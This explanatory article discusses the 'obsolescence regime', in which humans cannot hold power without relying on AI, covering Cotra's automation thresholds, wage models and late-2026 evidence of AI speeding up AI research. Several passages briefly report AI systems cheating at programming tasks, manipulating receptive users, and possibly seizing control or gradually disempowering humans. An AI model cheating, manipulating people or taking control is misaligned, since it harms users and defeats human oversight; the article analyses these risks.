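# The "obsolescence regime": when humans cannot exercise power without relying on AI systems

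## What is the "obsolescence regime", and where does the idea come from?

The obsolescence regime is a hypothetical condition in which humans cannot exercise power in the economy, politics or war without relying on AI systems. Most discussion of what happens to people as machines get better at their work is about jobs and wages. The obsolescence regime concerns leaders as much as workers, because it is about whether people can still run a company, win a war or govern without AI.

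In the obsolescence regime, almost anyone who tried to do without AI in business, war or government, however competent, would lose to rivals who relied on it. A chief executive who set prices and planned production with only her human staff would lose her customers to a firm whose AI systems revised both every hour. A general who waited for his officers to read the reconnaissance reports and draw up a plan would find that the other army's AI had moved its drones before the briefing ended. A minister who went into trade talks with a team of good economists but no AI would come out with a bad treaty, because the other side's AI had worked through every concession she might make.

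"Cannot" in the definition is therefore relative to rivals. The chief executive is still allowed to run her firm without AI, but she would no longer be competitive. Being competitive here means being able to hold a role against the available alternatives, taking into account quality, speed, cost and the difficulty of coordination.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a world that looks much like this. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* predicts that within 20 years AIs will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and the private sector, including soldiers and police. Patel thought that language models probably did no mission-critical work yet. But the share of workers who are AIs does not settle whether the definition applies. A government with 99 AI officials for every human one would still be outside the obsolescence regime if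 the humans could dismiss the AIs and go on governing as well as neighbouring governments do.

The regime also differs from one person's obsolescence at work. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes an engineer whose colleagues keep asking, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?", referring to Anthropic's AI model. When the engineer does, Claude produces an impressive solution within minutes. The engineer is hurt by no longer being treated as an authority. This is a real loss of standing, but it could happen to every engineer in the country while managers, voters and officials kept all the power they have now.

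### The phrase and its history

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI risk, is most closely associated with the phrase. In 2020 she wrote a report that compared neural networks with the human brain to estimate when AI would bring about what the interviewer Rob Wiblin later called a "qualitatively different future". By March 2023, when Wiblin interviewed her on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she was a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy and worried more about whether such AI would do what people wanted.

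Cotra had also just started a blog with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Its name, Planned Obsolescence, is the usual term for designing products to wear out. Piper and Cotra explained that much of their thinking was unwritten or available only in long technical reports, and that they hoped to reach a broader audience. The blog's first post, Cotra's *What we're doing here*, gave the subject as "a possible future in which AI is making all the most important decisions". The definition of the obsolescence regime adds that people could not simply take those decisions back, because whoever did so first would lose.

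It is uncertain when Cotra first used the phrase "obsolescence regime". In May 2023 she appeared on the podcast Hard Fork, in The New York Times' *The Surgeon General's Social Media Warning + A.I.'s Existential Risks* (2023), to explain how AI could lead to a doomsday scenario. In December 2024 she sat on a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit, recorded in The New York Times' *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). The phrase was in circulation by then. Envisioning's *The Obsolescence Regime* (2024), a technology newsletter issue from the same month, used it as a title and referred readers to the panel for its meaning.

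The idea is much older. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He supposed that machines could learn to think, argued that they would soon surpass human abilities, and concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as a precedent, but said almost nothing about how this would happen.

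In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought one such account to a wide audience in his Wired magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The essay quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was troubled by it before he learned who wrote it. Kaczynski suggests that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized. People would let machines make more decisions because the results are better. In time, the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for humans to make intelligently, and by then nobody could switch the machines off, because "turning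 them off would amount to suicide".

### What the definition requires

Kaczynski's passage moves through three claims without distinguishing them: first that people who refuse to use machines lose to those who use them, then that the users can no longer judge the machines' work, and finally that people add nothing even when they take part. Discussions of AI often conflate the same three claims.

The definition requires only that people who refuse to use AI lose out. Suppose the chief executive gives in and adopts AI, understands every recommendation it makes, and improves on half of them. She is useful, and she is in charge in the ordinary sense. She still lives in the obsolescence regime if she would lose the firm by giving up the AI, and if her counterparts in armies and ministries are in the same position.

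Most of the worry concerns a separate question, whether users can judge the work. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, which summarises the 2023 interview, Cotra compares humanity's position to that of an eight-year-old who has inherited an enormous fortune and must hire an adult to manage it. The child cannot do the job and, worse, has no good way to tell an honest candidate from a dishonest one who interviews well. People who understand the work may still lack the time to judge it. A speaker on the podcast episode *Introduction and AI Risks Overview* pictures AIs in companies, government and law enforcement making "thousands upon thousands of decisions per day that humans can't supervise", partly because they come so fast. An expert who is only short of time can learn something by checking a random sample of the decisions, but a sample is of little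 use to someone who, like the child, cannot judge them.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people can either take the time to check what the AIs do, which slows progress, or leave progress unhindered and "hand the AIs the power to take over". Competition discourages checking, since the firm or army that checks most carefully is also the slowest. But even if those who refuse to rely on AI lose out, checking need not fail, because plenty of work is hard to do but easy to verify.

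The claim that people add nothing is the strongest of the three. Cotra illustrates it with chess in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. If the aim were to win as many games as possible per dollar, computers playing alone would easily beat teams of humans and computers. A human with a computer partner can draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the partner on every move, which makes the human "pure deadweight". Cotra calls this stage supremacy, the highest of her three thresholds of automation. A guest on another episode of 80,000 Hours expects the same to happen with important decisions in general. The guest compares humans to 12-year-olds, whom employers do not hire even at low wages, and says that once machines are the better alternative, "It'll be seen as irresponsible to involve [humans] in important decisions".

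If people add nothing when they work with an AI, then people without AI certainly lose to it. But people who would lose to an AI on their own may still add something when they work with one. Wiblin, the host, granted that economists have many good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take a long time, because machines may have to be well above the human level before people cannot find work at all. That is a fair objection to the idea that people will soon be deadweight, but not to the obsolescence regime, which could begin while nearly everyone still has a job and does it well with AI's help.

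The chess example also has limits. Professional players still make a living without computers at the board because tournaments ban computer assistance and arbiters enforce the ban. People who refuse to use AI lose only where their rivals are free to use it. Regulators can sometimes prevent rivals from using it in a market, but there is no arbiter to enforce a ban in a war.

### Delegation, authority and power

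Someone can rely on AI just by asking it for advice. The larger changes come with delegation, which means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. AI agents make this practical. They are programs that take a goal and work towards it through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step.

Delegating to AI agents was not very useful when the phrase was new. In the March 2023 interview, Cotra said that signing up for a web service might take 20 small actions, and that people get each one right about 99.99% of the time, while models managed something like 80 or 90% on many tasks. If each step succeeds independently 90% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20), compared with 99.8% of the time at 99.99% per step. By 2026 Cotra was describing coding agents that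 run for long periods, start other agents and give them instructions.

A person who delegates can keep formal authority while losing practical power. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, for example by signing, voting or vetoing. Practical power is the ability to bring about what one decides, including against opposition. Suppose a general uses AI to read the reports, pick the targets and draft the orders, which he then signs. He still has formal authority. He also has practical power if he could refuse an order, substitute his own and still expect to win. If refusing means defeat, he has much less practical power, although he may still be able to choose which war to fight, or whether to fight one.

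A general who cannot fight without AI may still achieve more than any commander before him if the AI is excellent and obedient. That obedience depends on alignment, which means that the AI tries to do what the people it serves intend. According to an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, today's systems try to help and obey most of the time, but sometimes cheat at programming tasks and sometimes manipulate receptive users. Cheating is a nuisance when a programmer can throw the result away, but an army that cannot fight without its AI does not have that option.

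### A condition from which several outcomes can follow

The obsolescence regime is a state of dependence on AI systems. It can exist without an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the will of the people who were meant to direct them. Cotra distinguishes the two in the 2026 post. At the far end of automation, she writes, each country relies completely on armed forces that run without people, and AI systems could easily seize the world "if they wanted to". Capability and competition produce that reliance, but whether the systems would want to seize control depends on whether people succeed at alignment. A takeover could also happen outside the obsolescence regime, since a sufficiently capable AI might seize control of critical systems while most firms and governments could still manage without it.

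If alignment fails, the result need not be dramatic. The Imagining the Digital Future essay allows for a sudden revolution, but also for humans losing control "without noticing it" and dwindling in number over a generation. Since 2025, researchers have used the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of this general kind, in which human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. The pace matters because people can object to a change only while they still have some means of resisting it. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, opens with Narayanan's suggestion that the outside world holds AI back. Developers have to test a system in real conditions and wait for it to fail before it can learn from the failures, and people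 may not want to be test subjects. If that is right in most fields, dependence on AI will build up visibly over years, but it may still be hard to reverse.

There is also a case that the condition could turn out well. An essay from the research organisation Forethought discusses whether the best possible future is one in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. It opens with a line from Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict*, in which machines manage the world's affairs and conflict has become avoidable. The essay then covers several worries: whether the AIs would be aligned and ethically reflective enough, whether handing over decisions would let a few people grab power or lock in the values of the time, and whether a mixture of human and machine judgement would do better. Even perfectly obedient AI could enable a power grab if it obeyed only a small group.

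Forethought's question applies to people who can still answer no. In the obsolescence regime, a government that answered no on its own would fall behind those that had answered yes, so governments would have to refuse together.

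## When does a human stop being competitive with AI?

A government that refuses AI falls behind only if AI makes a large enough difference to its rivals. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses farming to show that people can be unable to compete without machines even when the machines still need people to run them. If farmers gave up their tractors and weeding machines and worked like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. If every human stopped farming, yields would fall by 100%, because the machines cannot grow anything on their own.

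Armies and companies could come to depend on AI before AI can do without people. An army, for example, might be unable to win without AI even though the AI still couldn't fight without human generals. The obsolescence regime would then have begun while people were still indispensable. With Cotra's three thresholds, we can judge how indispensable people are by how much a field would lose if they all left.

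### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Adequacy is the first point at which removing all humans from a sector would cut its output by less than 100%, because AI could just barely keep it going alone. Nobody is likely to notice this point, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just manage it. When Cotra wrote the post, she thought AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there. She expected progress to stop within weeks if teams of AI agents replaced every researcher. But she could also imagine tens of thousands of agents slowly advancing the field over years by writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code".

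Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow a sector more than removing the humans. A laboratory whose progress would fall by 70% without AI and by 60% without its staff has passed parity, but it still needs its staff. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar milestone, asking when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Cotra's own earlier milestone, "full automation of AI R&D", comes somewhat after parity, when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

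Supremacy is the first point at which removing humans would raise productivity. By then, their work is no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them, or the cost of their food.

Cotra applies the thresholds to two fields that she expects to set the pace for all the others. One is AI research. The other is AI production, which covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. That gives six milestones:

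| | Adequacy | Parity | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Within a couple of years of the 2026 post, perhaps already passed | Early 2030 | Within a year of research parity |
| AI production | After research supremacy | Mid 2032 | After production parity |

The two dates for parity are Cotra's medians, as reported in Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The other entries follow the order and rough intervals in her own post.

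Cotra's intervals are short because she expects each step to speed up the next. At research parity, there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. The systems they built could probably learn new skills, including how to run robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need. AI production would then depend mainly on making enough robots and putting AI in enough places. At production supremacy, she thinks people would be worse than useless in any physical contest that an alien could judge, such as mining ore or sending something into space.

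Other forecasters expect a longer wait, particularly for physical work. Redwood Research gives a median of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity, which it extends to include winning wars. After that point, an army would lose more by giving up AI than by giving up its people, so on this forecast the military side of the obsolescence regime would arrive by the mid-2030s at the latest. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain itself without people within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years.

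The gap between two median dates also overstates the usual delay between the events, as Redwood Research points out, because every forecast includes some chance of a very long wait and those chances compound. Cotra's dates for research parity and production parity are a little over two years apart, but if research parity did arrive in 2030, she would probably expect a shorter wait for production parity.

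### How a chess partner became dead weight

AI reached supremacy in chess, Cotra's example, in stages. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. For some years afterwards, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at working out which program to trust in which kind of position.

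A human chess player paired with a program helps by correctly overruling it. Suppose the player overrules the program five times in a game, and the changes all matter about equally. If four of them improve the move, the partnership is stronger than the program alone. As the program gets better, it leaves fewer mistakes for the player to catch, while the player, whose skill hasn't changed, misjudges moves as often as before. Once only one change in five is an improvement, the partnership would do better if the player stopped overruling the program. But a player who never overrules it contributes nothing and still takes up time.

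A chess program has access to the whole position, but few jobs give an AI all the relevant information. A sales manager, for example, may know from a remark over lunch that a customer is about to leave. People who have information the AI lacks can keep improving its decisions even if it reasons far better than they do. This advantage will shrink as employers give AI systems access to their meetings, messages and records.

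### The highest wage a person can command

Someone who is worse than a machine may still be worth hiring if they are cheap enough. An employer who can rent AI has no reason to pay a person more than the AI would charge for the same work, less the trouble of dealing with the person. The highest wage a person can command is therefore

w = c(h/a) − k

where c is the hourly price of AI, h is what the person produces in an hour, a is what the AI produces in an hour, and k is the hourly cost of coordinating with the person. Coordination includes briefing people, checking and correcting what they do, and waiting for them to finish.

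Suppose an AI system costs $5 an hour and a bookkeeper does a tenth as much work in that time. An hour of the bookkeeper's work replaces six minutes of the AI's, which would have cost $0.50. If coordinating with the bookkeeper costs $2 an hour, the employer would lose $1.50 an hour even if the bookkeeper worked for free, so offering to work for less does not help. At these prices, a person has to produce at least 40% as much as the AI for an employer to break even on taking them on unpaid.

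The wage the bookkeeper can command, w, can fall even if the bookkeeper is as productive as before. Halving the price of AI has the same effect on w as halving the bookkeeper's productivity. Even a positive w may be too low to live on. For example, if better software cut the cost of coordination to $0.20, the bookkeeper could command $0.30 an hour.

### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

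Economists have a good argument that people could still have useful work even if AI were better than them at everything, based on David Ricardo's early nineteenth-century work on trade. A country can gain by importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself, because making them would take workers away from something it does better still. Likewise, an AI that is better than people at everything cannot do everything at once. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* (Benzell and Fradkin) discusses a version of the argument in which people are to AI as ants are to people. Even then, people might have something useful to trade, because the AI's time has other uses.

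In the wage formula, c includes the value of those other uses. Suppose computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI time spent designing medicines is worth $1,000. An hour of AI bookkeeping then also costs $1,000, because it takes an hour away from designing medicines. A human bookkeeper who does a tenth as much in an hour as the AI saves $100 of AI time and, after $2 for coordination, can command up to $98 an hour. If data centres multiply until the next-best use of an hour of AI time is worth only $5, that maximum wage falls back to −$1.50.

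David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, accepts that in principle some profitable trade between people and machines will always be possible. But he thinks arranging the trade could cost more than it gains, partly because people would be so unreliable. This was his answer to Ricardo when he compared humans to 12-year-olds on 80,000 Hours. Putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation, in his view, would look like letting a child do the surgery on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Wiblin added that factories and offices would by then be built around AIs, so a human would slow the work down and introduce errors.

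If coordination takes up the AI's own time, scarcity can count against the worker. Suppose the AI spends t hours briefing and checking for every hour that a person works, and that the other costs of coordination are k₀. Then k = k₀ + ct, and the formula becomes

w = c(h/a − t) − k₀

Suppose the bookkeeper, who saves the AI six minutes an hour, needs nine minutes of its attention. The term in brackets is then negative, so a higher price of AI makes the bookkeeper less employable. With AI time at $1,000 an hour, the employer loses $50 an hour before counting anything else. Comparative advantage therefore protects only people who save more AI time than they use. Gardeners and cleaners could easily meet that condition, because their work is self-contained and easy to inspect. Managers, analysts and officials, whose decisions matter most to the obsolescence regime, would find it harder because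 their work has to fit in with everyone else's.

### What economic models predict after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Restrepo works out where wages would settle if AI could do all economically valuable work and computing power kept growing without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand (or become infinitely valuable) for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. He suggests that supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, while his examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics, decision-making, policing and national security. Most of the work of exercising power is therefore bottleneck work.

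In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If people kept one bottleneck to themselves, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would become more and more expensive until it was worth using computers there too. Ricardo's argument therefore does not imply that people will keep some essential job to themselves for good.

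If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker earns the value of the computing power that their work saves. This is the c(h/a) of the wage formula, without k. Restrepo's model has no cost of coordinating with people, so in it everyone can earn something.

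People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, since otherwise employers would replace them. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may be of this kind. According to an article on the paper in Fortune (2026), this is because most jobs are not important enough to be worth automating. People who do such work can keep their jobs, but they are not essential, which affects their bargaining power.

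Labour's share of income can be no higher than H/(Q + H), where H is the combined computing power of human brains and Q is that of the economy's computers, so it tends towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, ten billion people would total only 10^28.

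A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This also answers much of the worry about coordination costs, because people in the zone would only have to deal with each other. But they would have to outbid the AI economy for land, materials and energy. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to expand the supply of some of them. Duvenaud is less hopeful about the long run. In interview highlights posted by Wiblin, he describes people living in luxury, possibly for a long time, while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or power runs short, and setting some aside to keep people alive means giving up more and more production. Duvenaud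 calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and does not treat it as inevitable.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) focuses on the path to full automation. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do everything below a threshold that rises over time. With a fixed stock of machines, wages first rise as automation makes the economy more productive, then fall as people crowd into the few remaining tasks. Investment in more machines pushes wages back up as long as some tasks still require people. When none do, workers are interchangeable with machines, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. In simulations of full automation within 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as it would under business as usual, but wages collapse. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages can rise forever.

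A collapse in wages is compatible with Restrepo's result because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's wages fall from the high level they reach when the economy is partly automated. Today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation, so they could lose much of their earnings without falling below Restrepo's floor. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly object that it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

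They also doubt that full automation would come quickly, because AI that can do a job may still cost more than a person. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already handle, which estimated that employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Because the analysis covers only image recognition, it is a weak guide to office work that general-purpose models can do without a specially built system.

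Humans may stay competitive at physical work for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects come easily to people but take machines far more computation than logic does. If machines could never do some essential physical task, labour would keep a fixed share of income indefinitely. If automating the task only takes a great deal of computation, labour keeps that share for a while. In Bara's numerical example, labour's share falls to a half after 11.5 years, when machines take over the cognitive work, and to zero after about 92 years, when they take over the rest. The second date depends heavily on the assumption that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over the physical work after about 27 years. In the long period between the two dates, labour still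 receives half of all income for doing the physical work, so workers could be well paid long after their judgement had stopped being competitive.

### When a human veto lowers accuracy

A human who reviews AI decisions can do harm, even if they are good at spotting mistakes. This matters for people in power because they spend much of their time approving or rejecting what others have prepared, and they might hope to stay useful by doing the same for AI.

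Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases, or 950 out of 1,000. A reviewer overrides 100 of its decisions, and the AI was right in 80 of those. Suppose that the reviewer's own answer is correct in all 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and that overriding a correct decision always produces a wrong one. The number of correct decisions is then

950 − 80 + 20 = 890

so accuracy falls from 95% to 89%.

This reviewer is skilled at finding the AI's mistakes. The AI is wrong in only 5% of its decisions but in 20% of those the reviewer overrides, which is four times the rate expected from overriding at random. The reviewer also catches 20 of the AI's 50 mistakes. The overrides still lower accuracy, because overriding helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. If the reviewer gives the right answer in only 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, that threshold rises to about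 56%.

Human reviewers find it harder to improve on an AI's decisions as the AI gets more accurate. An AI with 99.9% accuracy makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. If a reviewer overrides two of those decisions, one of them must be the mistake just for the reviewer to match the AI's accuracy.

Reviewers can do better if they have options other than overriding the AI. In the example, the reviewer could send the 100 doubtful cases to a panel of experts or a different AI. If this second review settled all of them correctly, accuracy would rise to 97%. It would also delay decisions, which may be acceptable in a hospital but not in an air-defence battery.

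The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the AI decides which hospital patients can go home, and each of the reviewer's 100 overrides keeps a patient in for another night. A needless night costs $1,000, while sending home someone who is seriously ill costs $20,000. The 80 mistaken overrides then cost $80,000, and the 20 justified ones save $400,000. Accuracy still falls to 89%, but the hospital is $320,000 better off. With four mistaken overrides for every justified one, a veto saves money if each mistake it prevents costs more than four times as much as each one it causes. As Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, people may therefore still need to check all the work of a model that is right 99% of the time, since a single spreadsheet error can cost a company millions of dollars.

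However, the hospital could tell the AI how bad each kind of mistake is, and the AI could then keep the doubtful patients in without the reviewer having to overrule it. The reviewer would still be useful if they had information about the patients that the AI lacked, or if the hospital was not sure the AI was pursuing the goal it had been given.

### When people want a human for its own sake

Sometimes people care who does the work as well as how well it is done. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where audiences pay to see human struggle and achievement. A machine that ran faster than any sprinter would not be a substitute. In the wage formula, this preference is the extra amount a customer will pay for a human. If clients would pay $20 an hour more to deal with a person, the bookkeeper whose wage came to −$1.50 could earn $18.50.

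Restrepo doubts that such preferences go very far outside fields like sport. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best therapists, knew its patient perfectly and never got tired, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Probably few would, because patients mainly want to get well, but someone who goes to confession may still want a human priest to hear it.

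Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising even after full automation became possible. The same preference for people can justify a less accurate way of making decisions. A defendant might choose a human judge who is right 89% of the time over a machine that is right 95% of the time, believing that only a person should send someone to prison.

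People can keep acting on such preferences as long as others can't gain an advantage over them by choosing machines instead. Sports fans can insist on human athletes indefinitely, because nobody gains an advantage over them by watching robots. Voters who insist on human generals, however, are safe only if neighboring countries do the same.

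## How close were AI systems to this point by late 2026?

AI laboratories came closest to this point. By late 2026, a laboratory that gave up AI would probably have fallen behind its rivals, although it still needed its human researchers. Most other businesses were managing without AI.

The evidence concerns three different things: what AI can do, what people use it for, and who still decides. For example, an AI may be able to write a sound plan for a bank merger, and banks may use it to write such plans. But a bank's directors still decide as long as they can reject the plan and get a good one some other way.

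### AI laboratories

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing put Claude's share of the company's code contributions at over 90% in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Engineers still choose what to build and check the result, so Claude's share of the engineering work as a whole is smaller than its share of the code.

Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, estimated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he considered (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If Claude takes more lines than a person to do the same thing, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with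 him.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The models may have overstated Claude's share, but even if the true figures were half as large in both months, the share would have risen steeply, from under 0.5% to 13%.

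Google DeepMind's engineers kept more of the decisions. By October, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Steering could mean anything from a one-line correction to an afternoon's work. The other 12% of changes is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 26%, which covered research as well as code. DeepMind also reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was describing AI's help in building successor models as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

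The most detailed outside evidence concerns AI capabilities and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not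 the cause.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other laboratories' models. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, unlike much of research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about the 80%. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

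The result surprised several people who follow the field closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the AI labs had publicly said much the same thing.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold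 for accelerated progress, but said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed of current models.

### What a laboratory would lose by giving up AI

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how far a laboratory would fall behind without AI. Let Anthropic's pace before October 2025 be 1, so that its pace now is 1.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then giving up AI would reduce the pace to

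1.9 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.18

which is 38% slower. In a year, the laboratory would make as much progress as an otherwise identical rival made in about seven and a half months. With METR's lowest and highest estimates of the acceleration, 1.1 and 2.9, the slowdown would be 7% or 52%. All three figures are probably too low for a laboratory that gave up AI completely, because Anthropic's engineers already had some help from AI before October 2025 and the calculation lets them keep it.

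In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up individual researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress. She now works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to provide half of that progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3. If software used to provide two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

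Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

S = √(L × K)

where S is the rate of software progress, L is the effective amount of research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. With K fixed, doubling S takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's best guess is that AI now multiplies each researcher's labour by about ten, as if the researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

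The estimate depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling software progress would take a little under five times the labour instead of nine. If Cotra's figure of ten is right and the exponent is 0.5, giving up AI would cut a laboratory's software progress by about two-thirds, since 1/√10 is about 0.32.

Anthropic had probably not reached parity, the point at which losing its AI would hurt it more than losing its research staff. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Even so, Anthropic may already have been unable to stay at the frontier without AI.

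### Professional tasks and forecasting

In other professions, AI does best on single, well-described assignments. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take professionals seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges preferred the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to a human's or called it a tie 83% of the time. AI did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take a person several days. As of March, the best system tested had completed 4.17% of them to a professional standard.

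These results conflict less than they seem to, because failures compound over a long project, as they do over the steps of signing up for a web service. If AI did each of 17 independent parts as well as a professional 83% of the time, all 17 would be good enough only about 4% of the time. Real projects don't divide this neatly, and the two tests cover different kinds of work. Both results predate most of the models released in 2026.

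Researchers at MIT FutureTech expect AI to improve broadly and fairly steadily. They project that by 2029 it could succeed 80–95% of the time at most of the tasks they studied, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). But they count work of "minimally sufficient" quality as a success, and a company that wants to beat its rivals usually needs better work than that.

People in power spend much of their time judging what is likely to happen, and by late 2026 AI systems could do this about as well as the best humans. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and that no AI had won it before. Metaculus also compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval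 Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

Bots that match professional forecasters in accuracy still have an advantage in volume. A government could ask them for new forecasts on thousands of questions every morning, which ten professionals could not provide. However, Metaculus gives its contestants precise questions that later events will settle, whereas a minister has to work out which questions to ask and then decide what to do about the answers.

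### How Cotra's forecasts for 2026 turned out

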